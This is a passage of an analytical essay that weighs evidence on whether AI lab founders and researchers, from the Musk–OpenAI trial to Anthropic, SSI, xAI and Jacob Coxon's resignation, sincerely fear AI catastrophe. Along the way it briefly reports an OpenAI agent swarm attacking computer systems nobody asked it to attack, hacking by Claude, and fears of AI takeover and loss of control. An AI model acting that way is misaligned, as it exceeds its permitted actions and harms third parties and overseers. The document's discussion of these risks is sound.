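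The rule relies on the founder's own estimates, and q1 is easy to get wrong. Most people think they are more careful than their competitors, and Google's managers could have made the same calculation about OpenAI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified for Musk at the trial, said that the prize for being first may make safety "a secondary consideration", and that until somebody solves the safety problem "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". Local News Matters reports that Russell agreed the same incentives would apply to Musk if his car company, Tesla, was also developing human-level AI. If a new laboratory makes the others hurry, its founder should include the added risk in q1. Altman's May email gives no sign that he did, but it was only a few lines long and he may have considered this elsewhere.

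### The 2017 talks over control

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity he had paid for into a business. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury, citing Brockman's private notes among other evidence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports. The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks that spring.

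The evidence varies in quality. The founders testified under oath, but years after the events and with billions of dollars at stake. They wrote the emails at the time, but often to persuade the recipients. Brockman wrote his journal for himself, which makes it the most valuable source, but the public has seen only the parts that lawyers and the company chose to show. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking from the journal and prints longer extracts, which also have gaps.

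Much of the trial concerned a few weeks in 2017. By then the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars of computing power. OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from that summer, in which Musk agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. After an OpenAI program beat the best human players at a one-on-one video game in August, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. The founders then spent six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

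Musk wanted 50 to 60% of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI. He also wanted to be chief executive. In September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He described a board that might grow to 16 people, which would leave him with about a quarter of the influence. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract to give up control later. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that when the others asked what would happen if Musk died, he said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", which Altman called "hair-raising".

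Brockman testified that Musk claimed a majority stake because of his business experience and said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. He also described an August 2017 meeting that began with gifts. Musk had given Teslas to some of the staff, and Sutskever had painted a picture of one to thank him. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that when they discussed a division of shares that Musk disliked, he said "I decline", picked up the painting and stormed out, saying he would withhold new funding until they had settled things.

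On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They feared that Musk would end up with absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. They wrote that they shared Musk's worry that the head of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and said they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much. They also admitted that they had let the thought of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had kept quiet about control because they thought their own shares were good enough.

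Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for their start-up. In court he said that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined, that his partners had gone back on what they had agreed, and that they really wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he called this "the final straw".

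Musk might have demanded control because he feared dangerous AI and trusted nobody else with it, or because he simply likes to be in charge. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending the world may still save for a city on Mars, since the world will more likely survive, though the plan would be odd for someone who expected to die soon. If Brockman remembered correctly, the Mars testimony does show that Musk expected a very large G.

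### Musk's gifts and his exit

Musk was OpenAI's largest donor in its early years. OpenAI said at its launch that he had committed as much as $1 billion, and in 2023 he posted that he had given $100 million. Under questioning in April 2026 he put the total at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", made up of quarterly donations and office rent. He said he had also given his ideas and reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. The quarterly donations stopped after the quarrel, but he kept paying the rent until 2020, two years after he left the board. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million at the start and later a multiple of that in shares for employees. Brockman told a prospective donor in the early days that he was giving $100,000, but never did, according to The Verge Today's *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026).

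The $38 million is under 4% of the pledge and less than 0.05% of what Musk reportedly wanted for Mars. Most of it may also have cost him little at the time. According to The Republic, which puts the total at $40 million, most of the money came through donor-advised funds. Money in such a fund already belongs to charity, and the donor can only suggest which cause should receive it. By sending it to OpenAI, Musk gave up the chance to support another cause, but he could not have spent the money on himself.

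Brockman recorded a conclusion about Musk's beliefs from this in his journal on 6 November 2017. He was describing a conversation with Zilis about how a nonprofit could ever raise billions, and wrote that Musk was not going to risk his personal money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?"

The decision rule suggests an answer. A gift makes sense only if it changes the risk, and Musk was losing faith that OpenAI could do that. In January 2018 he told his partners they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that December he put their chance of mattering, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%". Brockman testified that Musk's engagement "depended directly on how likely he thought it was we'd succeed" (Lopatto, 2026). A man who thought OpenAI was doomed would have stopped paying whether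 he was frightened of AI or wanted to own a successful company.

Musk's next actions fit both descriptions. He proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and when the others refused, he left the board in February 2018. In Brockman's account of the parting, reported in TechYes' *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026), Musk planned to develop AGI inside Tesla because there had to be a counterweight to Google, and he meant to keep this secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it".

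Musk's later refusal of shares in OpenAI is weak evidence that he was not motivated by money. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it offered him shares. He declined them and asked only that the announcement make clear he had no financial interest. Three months earlier, he had judged that the company had no chance of mattering, so he was giving up shares he thought would be worth little, whatever they are worth now.

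Musk founded a for-profit AI company, xAI, in 2023. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether running an AI company for profit creates a safety risk. Musk said it creates "some safety risk" and agreed that xAI has the same problem.

### Brockman's billion

Brockman's journal was the most damaging evidence against OpenAI's side. In August 2017, during the founders' negotiations, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* quotes more of the passage, in which Brockman calls this the only chance to "get out from Elon" and complains that accepting Musk's terms would wreck both their freedom to choose and "the economics". Under the split he and Sutskever had proposed, Brockman would have held 11%, so the company would have had to be worth about $9 billion for his stake to reach $1 billion.

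In November Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting the charity without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman and Sutskever never gave Musk the commitment he wanted because they thought it would be deceptive, and that they would have stayed with a nonprofit if it could have raised enough money.

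In 2019 Brockman received a stake in OpenAI's new for-profit arm. He told the jury that the stake was now worth nearly $30 billion. That is about 3.5% of the company's $852 billion valuation. Newsday (2026) reports that he had invested no money of his own. The Information notes that OpenAI's founding documents said it was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

Brockman explained that when he wrote the journal line, he was at "a fork in the road" between accepting Musk's terms and starting again without him. He was asking himself which path he would be happy with, and thought, "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then asked why he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman said he and his colleagues had built its value with "blood, sweat and tears" since Musk left. Molo repeated the question several times, and the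 judge remarked that Brockman "hasn't really answered" it, according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. Brockman also testified that his financial interests still come second to the mission, according to Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

Molo used the stake to argue that greed had driven Brockman all along. But Brockman did not choose a $30 billion fortune in 2017, when his highest recorded hope was $1 billion. The journal line is better evidence of what he wanted then, and it shows that G was on his mind. It is only weak evidence about his p(doom). If 30% of start-up founders who fear a catastrophe would write such a line in a private journal, and 40% of those who don't, an observer who was 50% confident that Brockman feared a catastrophe should lower that to 43%.

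He chooses every day to keep the $29 billion, and that is stronger evidence of what he believes. But OpenAI says the nonprofit's stake is worth about $200 billion, so giving it his money would add less than 15%. Someone worried about catastrophic risk might reasonably doubt that this would make anyone safer. He would then have to explain why he doesn't spend the money on safety elsewhere, and nobody seems to have asked him that in court.

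### The verdict and the motives

The trial ended without a ruling on either side's account of its own motives or its opponent's. On 18 May 2026 the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. OpenAI's lawyer said the result confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called it "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

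The documents show fear and self-interest side by side, sometimes in the same email. In January 2018 Brockman urged Musk to put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wrote this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". Four months earlier, in a call about turning OpenAI into a company, Sutskever had suggested that its mission could be to "minimize ex risk", meaning the risk of human extinction, by building friendly AGI. Musk, who had just said that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", liked the idea of a new company bound to the mission.

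Private remarks like these count against the theory that the founders invented the fear for the public. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion that people talked about the end of the world to attract funders who believed in it, because Musk was such a funder, and he was on the call and received the email. Altman's May 2015 message was also a pitch to him. The November 2017 journal extracts that OpenAI published were not written for a funder, and they discuss money, loyalty and who would run the company, but not extinction. The omission is only weak evidence, though, because both sides chose their extracts for a dispute about money and promises.

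Musk had less reason to pretend to his partners, since he was the one paying. His outburst about DeepMind came in an email about salaries, where it gained him nothing, and it is probably the best evidence of real fear in the collection, though what he feared was DeepMind winning. A reader who started with a 50% estimate that Altman and Brockman feared a catastrophe should still be close to 50% after reading the file. The same person can want a billion dollars and have a 25% p(doom), and under the decision rule each is a reason to build.

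## Leaving to start a rival: Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and xAI

The race argument spread beyond OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. All three men had described AI as a grave danger and now run companies that compete to build it.

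Researchers often leave large laboratories to start companies, whatever they think about extinction. Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019 and Character.AI in 2021, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. None of them presented their company as a way to prevent a catastrophe, so leaving to start a rival is weak evidence of fear. We can learn more from what the founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and xAI gave up and what they did differently from Cohere or Mistral.

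### Anthropic and the reasons for leaving

Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020. He was its vice president of research and had overseen GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. Those who joined him included his sister Daniela, the policy director Jack Clark and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. They gave up senior posts, any OpenAI shares that had not yet vested, and access to computing power supplied by Microsoft. OpenAI shares later became extremely valuable (Brockman's stake is worth $30 billion), but nobody could have counted on that in 2020. The founders also soon had new funding, because investors put $124 million into Anthropic in May 2021.

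When OpenAI announced the departures, it said the group planned a project with less product development and more research. In 2023 Amodei told Fortune that the group had believed models would keep improving as companies put more computing power into them, but that computing power alone would not give them good values. His fullest account came much later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he went into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research, then faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, and that a careful company could make the whole industry safer. In terms of the founder's decision rule, he thought q1 was lower than q0.

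Amodei wrote this account six years after leaving, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it needs support from earlier evidence. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems can go wrong by accident. Few machine-learning researchers were publishing on that subject then, and he had no company to promote. The paper is better evidence of a lasting concern than the founding of Anthropic is, though it does not show that he feared extinction.

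At least three other motives could have produced the same departure. One is a struggle over who would run OpenAI. In a 2023 memo, Sutskever complained that Altman had taken no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Lawyers in Musk's lawsuit read from the memo when they questioned Sutskever under oath in 2025. Someone who lost such a dispute might well leave, whether or not he feared AI. But the dispute may have been about safety, since someone who distrusts his colleagues with a dangerous technology has a good reason to want control of it.

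Scientific ambition is another. People who believed that bigger models would keep getting better could see that as a danger or an opportunity. Ivan Vendrov describes both attitudes among Anthropic's staff in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026). He joined in a junior role in late 2022, when about forty people worked in the office. At lunch somebody said that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and an awkward pause followed. Vendrov is recalling the gist from memory. If the pause was as he remembers it, fear was the respectable reason to give for working at Anthropic, which suggests that many people felt it and also that someone who didn't would have learned to keep quiet.

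The last is money. By November 2022, according to Vendrov, Anthropic was pursuing uses such as automated customer support to earn revenue, which would help it raise money, train bigger models and do more research. This was very different from a project with less product development. Seeking revenue is consistent with the founders' safety plan if that plan needed the largest models, but equally consistent with running an ordinary business. After a sushi chef catered a dinner in the office, one co-founder objected on the company's messaging system that they were "not here to get rich and eat caviar".

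Amodei's fear of AI catastrophe explains what kind of company he started better than it explains why he started one. Without it, he would probably still have worked in AI, because his interest in medicine had led him there, and he might still have fallen out with OpenAI's leaders. But he seems less likely to have written the 2016 paper or gathered a founding team so interested in safety.

### Safe Superintelligence and the refusal to sell

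Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he helped remove Altman as chief executive and then supported his return. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) attributes their quarrel to ideology and says Sutskever was trying to prevent development fast enough to endanger the public. His memos to the board give reason to doubt this explanation, because his main complaint in them was that Altman lied and set executives against one another.

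A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and that the company would do nothing else until it had built one. In its launch statement, SSI said this plan would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

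Giving up revenue makes this choice look much more telling than Anthropic's, but it has cost Sutskever less than it seems. It does spare him commercial pressure, which a worried founder would want to avoid, since a company with customers has to release something every few months. But investors have funded SSI while it has nothing to sell, and the founder's shares have gained value in the meantime. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with neither a product nor revenue. According to Globes, the total raised had reached $7 billion by August 2026, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia.

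An ambitious scientist with no fear of catastrophe could also choose this plan. Customer support and monthly releases take time from research, and anyone who expects to reach superintelligence first will consider a chatbot's income trivial by comparison. If 20% of worried founders with Sutskever's reputation would forgo products, compared with 10% of unworried ones, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a 50% estimate that he is worried rises to 67%. Those percentages are guesses, but a ratio much higher than 2 would be hard to defend.

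Making the promise required no sacrifice from Sutskever, so it is evidence of his beliefs only if he keeps it. SSI kept it for two years. In August 2026, Globes described investors pressing for progress and quoted one of them, Gavin Baker, as saying that a first language model would appear within days. No launch seems to have followed by early December. SSI is still competing for computing power. *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that it secured access to Nvidia's newest platform in July. SSI also reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company, so Sutskever passed up an early and certain payment, as founders often do when they expect to be worth more later.

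If SSI sells a language model short of superintelligence, it will break its promise, but this would not prove that the fear was false. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the plan might change if the work took a long time, and that letting the world see powerful AI in use had value. Gradual release gives the public and governments time to react, so a person worried about the risk can argue either for it or for waiting.

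SSI's silence is harder to reconcile with the safety explanation. 机器之心 notes that the company had published no research in its first two years. If Sutskever has found ways to make powerful AI safer, other companies cannot use them, and a catastrophe caused by one of those companies would kill SSI's staff too. Perhaps he has found nothing yet, or thinks publishing would also make AI more capable. But a founder who mainly wanted to win would probably keep his research secret too.

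### Musk's warnings and xAI

Musk has warned about AI for longer than either of them. In 2014 he said that building it was like "summoning the demon", and in 2017 he told American state governors that it was a fundamental risk to civilization. He registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, which Musk signed. He announced xAI in July, and the company introduced its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

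The sequence counts against Musk, because a six-month pause would have helped a company starting from nothing to catch up. But he had wanted a counterweight to Google since 2015, and by Brockman's account he already planned in 2018 to build one inside Tesla. By 2023 he had been both warning about AI and wanting to build it for years, so founding xAI is weak evidence about whether his fear had changed.

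Musk also offered a theory of safety, telling the television host Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. If he believed this, he could expect building such an AI to lower the risk. The theory is weak, since people have driven animals to extinction despite finding them interesting, and Musk could have adopted it on little more than a hunch.

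His later remark that he would rather be a participant than a spectator suggests a simpler motive. If his participation makes no difference to whether AI arrives, and he doesn't claim that it makes AI safer, then the first half of the decision rule is zero and only G, the enjoyment of taking part, remains. That reason applies equally whether someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 20%.

Musk's remark about wanting to be alive to see the outcome, even a bad one, only partly explains why he builds AI, because he could also see the outcome from outside the industry. The remark does suggest that he minds a catastrophe less than most people would, which lowers L, the loss he would weigh against his own gain. Someone with that attitude could sincerely estimate a 20% risk and build AI anyway.

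CNBC reported that by May 2024 xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose as well as to profit. Yet that August Musk publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest AI developers, including xAI. OpenAI opposed it. Musk's support had little consequence for him once the bill failed, but he would have had less reason to accept rules for his own company if he had used his warnings only to slow competitors.

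Even if Musk did not fear AI, he would very likely have founded something like xAI. He would still have had his rivalry with Google and OpenAI, a car company that needed AI, and a long habit of entering industries that others thought were closed to newcomers. Someone who had put the chance that Musk feared a catastrophe at 50% therefore has no good reason to change that estimate because he founded xAI.

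### Where a worried founder and an ambitious one would differ

Both would hire the best researchers they could, buy as many chips as possible and tell investors they expected to lead the field. Both would have a safety team, because businesses don't want to buy a chatbot that embarrasses them. They would differ when protecting against a catastrophe would mean losing the lead.

A founder worried about catastrophic risk should be more willing than an ambitious one to accept a rule that stops work when safeguards fall short, especially if outsiders can enforce it. The worried founder should also want to give safety methods away, while an ambitious one would guard any method that attracts customers. Worried founders should be more willing to share control too, although one who trusts only himself might refuse out of fear. Anthropic's share structure, which leaves the founders with most of the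 votes, could therefore reflect either ambition or fear.

A founder who builds AI only because others will build it anyway should also try to stop them. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he is unsure whether the belief that you would do it more safely justifies building a technology that threatens everyone. But he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason also has a duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". Whether founders do this is a good test of whether they believe the race argument, because an ambitious founder who was ahead would not want to end the race.

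### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026 Amodei appeared to do what Soares asks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

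Amodei proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and by November it had begun working with outside evaluators. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

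Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. The proposal is meant to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front and spends less on competing, so an unworried chief executive in Amodei's position might have welcomed the plan too. In June, Anthropic had similarly supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries also stopped (Fortune, 2026). A worried leader has reason to insist on this condition, since stopping alone would hand the lead to others, but it also means that Anthropic gives up nothing until they agree.

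Amodei's change of position is more informative than the proposal. Cohen and his colleagues found that an insider's trades predicted more when they broke from routine, and Amodei's reversal was a similar break. He had long thought that a slowdown made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. As late as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he criticized people who had "called for extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. He reversed himself after specific events alarmed him, as a person acting on beliefs would.

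Four days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon had also resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and senior colleagues had publicly agreed with him. His first post drew 169 million views within days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that Amodei agreed with the diagnosis too but rejected the temporary ban that Coxon thought might be needed. An unworried chief executive facing that much anger among staff would also have had to say something. The essay is still some evidence that Amodei is worried, but a likelihood ratio of around 1.5 seems generous enough.

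### Amodei's exchange with Nathan Calvin

A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked in October. The bill would have overridden parts of state AI laws, and Mowshowitz objected that the federal standard it offered in exchange was too weak (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the wording. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (reported in Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

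Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that seemed at odds with its founding purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets them out:

- Four concerned speed: a team designing the company's own chips, $500 billion of computing deals, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on computing to accelerate AI research.
- Two concerned Anthropic's own rules. It had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, even alone, if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, and it had added a weaker framework with nothing binding on the use of models inside the company.
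- Three concerned its dealings with government: the draft bill, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration.

Amodei replied on 21 October that Anthropic's safety choices over the same year had been "very costly to us commercially" and "far outweigh" Calvin's list. He named nine of these choices. For each one, the last column of the table below gives a motive that could have led a chief executive who wasn't worried about catastrophic risk to do the same.

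| Amodei's example | Likely cost | Rival motive |
|---|---|---|
| Backing SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political goodwill | Rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than some rivals |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Customers whose legitimate work the safeguards block | Avoiding liability and scandal |
| Holding back the Mythos models from February to June | Part of a lead of several months | Avoiding blame for cyberattacks |
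| Publishing an essay on AI policy | Very little | Influence |
| A clash with the Department of War | Government business | Loyalty of staff and customers |
| Supporting export controls | Goodwill among chip sellers | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing companies under Chinese control | Sales | Standing in Washington |
| Publishing long reports on its models | Staff time and bad headlines | Trust among business customers |
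| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | 5% of the company | Goodwill before the share sale |

Mythos is the best of these examples. For four months, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models, and Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of its lead. But the danger was misuse by hackers. Most of the examples concern misuse, China or politics, and someone who thought misalignment very unlikely could have approved all of them.

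Amodei replied that the first four items on Calvin's list were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled its dealings with government better, and defended the changes to its rules as necessary flexibility. The spending figures support him only in part. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers. Most went to research and development, which is ordinary for a company trying to stay ahead, as both explanations predict Anthropic would.

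The abandoned commitment to stop is harder to explain away. Such a rule should distinguish a worried founder from an ambitious one, and Anthropic gave it up as the models became more dangerous. Amodei still writes that the company would stop if he came to think safe AI impossible, but nobody outside the company can check when he reaches that conclusion. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for safety research. CA23 doubts that the lead will last even a month by then. If CA23 is right, the plan is a poor one, but people who sincerely fear a catastrophe could still have chosen it.

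Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's nine choices cost Anthropic a great deal, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. This affects what the choices reveal about Amodei's own beliefs. A chief executive who owned 2% of a company would bear only $20 million of every $1 billion it gave up, and would share the decision with directors, lawyers and staff. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. A chief executive who wasn't worried about catastrophic risk would still have to keep many of those practices or lose these employees to a competitor.

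## Resigning or staying: Jacob Coxon, Geoffrey Hinton and those who remained

Amodei, Sutskever and Musk all kept building AI after they left OpenAI, but Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, stopped. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He had worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data.

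Coxon was an ordinary employee, so his resignation alone does not show what his bosses believed. It is a useful comparison because, within a week, several more senior people said much the same about the danger but kept their jobs, and another joined an OpenAI board.

### What Coxon gave up

Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon said he left after four. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him saying he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Critics dispute how long he was there, and paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, but on every account he left before his first shares vested. He did not say how many he gave up. At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for, even a junior researcher's shares could have been worth a great deal.

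He kept his shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own share sale at a reported valuation of more than $1 trillion, so he may already have been rich. Without knowing the size of both holdings, nobody can work out what fraction of his wealth he gave up.

The timing of his exit is more informative. Anyone who quits loses their unvested shares, but someone who was simply tired of the job would usually wait two more months to collect the first batch. Coxon could have waited too. In a Wall Street Journal interview that To Vima carries, he said that things could be out of control "by the end of next year", which was more than fifteen months away. Perhaps he felt that each week of pretraining increased the danger, or wanted to speak before Anthropic's share sale, then expected in October. He may also have seen that people would trust him more if he left with nothing.

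Suppose 3% of worried researchers in Coxon's position would have left before their shares vested, compared with 0.5% of unworried ones. His early departure would then be six times as likely if he was worried, which would raise a 50% estimate that he feared a catastrophe to 86%. Both percentages for leaving early are guesses, but the one for unworried researchers should be low, because they had little reason to leave before their shares vested.

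### The attention he gained

Coxon also gained publicity. His first post drew 169 million views, and national television programmes interviewed him. Someone who wanted fame or a career as a campaigner might have thought that worth a few months' shares.

But he could not have known how widely the post would spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignations with similar warnings. Jan Leike's exit from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon had never posted on X before, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. He could reasonably have expected a few days of attention within the industry.

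Coxon tried to get an audience. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. He later said he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response", in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), which seems somewhat inconsistent with giving a national newspaper an exclusive. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the posts. Lambert still believes Coxon acted sincerely, though he thinks the chance of extinction is too low to be worth discussing.

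The press arrangements are poor evidence either way, because someone who resigns to warn the public would seek press coverage, and so would someone who resigns to become famous. If the prospect of attention would have doubled the share of unworried researchers willing to leave early, from 0.5% to 1%, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the estimate rises from 50% to 75% instead of 86%.

### Those who agreed with him

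Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, was replying to Coxon when he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. "Jacob is correct here," he began, adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Common Dreams quotes a later clarification in which he called the risk from present models low. His worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

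Hubinger, who is senior at Anthropic but does not run it, stayed at the company. His figure could be read as marketing, but his admission about the missing plan is harder to explain that way, since few investors want to hear that the company cannot yet control what it is trying to build.

Dario Amodei also stayed, and he was in a position to change the company's course. He told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", as paddo reports. He risked little by saying so, since he had already given his own 25% estimate and Hubinger had publicly supported Coxon. The two men's views were also closer than the resignation suggested. Coxon told ABC that Amodei's call to slow down was "great" and "a substantial step" towards what he wanted.

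Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a warning two days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki also stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

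On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then left and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In the same week as his appointment, he wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* adds his view that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

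Christiano's belief is easier to establish than the others' because he stated it long before this seat was on offer. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes a 2023 podcast in which he put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%. To join, he also gave up part of his work advising the American government on AI, since he must now stay out of its dealings with OpenAI and all its evaluations of models. If we accept that he is worried, his decision to join is evidence about the post. He presumably expects the committee to have some real influence, and Jordan News describes it as having the final word on releasing new models.

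### Why the same fear leads to different choices

The rule for founders, (q0 − q1) × L + G > 0, also applies to employees if q0 is the risk when the person leaves and q1 the risk when they stay. One employee's decision changes the risk very little. Suppose two researchers both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, with the loss L set at 1,000 as before and the personal gain from staying, G, set at 0.05. The first thinks that staying would raise the risk by 0.01 percentage points, so the total is −0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05 and the researcher leaves. The second thinks that staying would lower the risk by the same amount, so the total is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 and the researcher stays. As with the founders, neither choice would change if both put the probability at 60%.

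The difference between Coxon and Hubinger could come largely from their jobs. Worried researchers can easily conclude that their work adds to the danger if they do pretraining, or reduces it if they do alignment research. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* likewise interprets Coxon's exit as a sign that he found the race argument too weak a reason to keep working.

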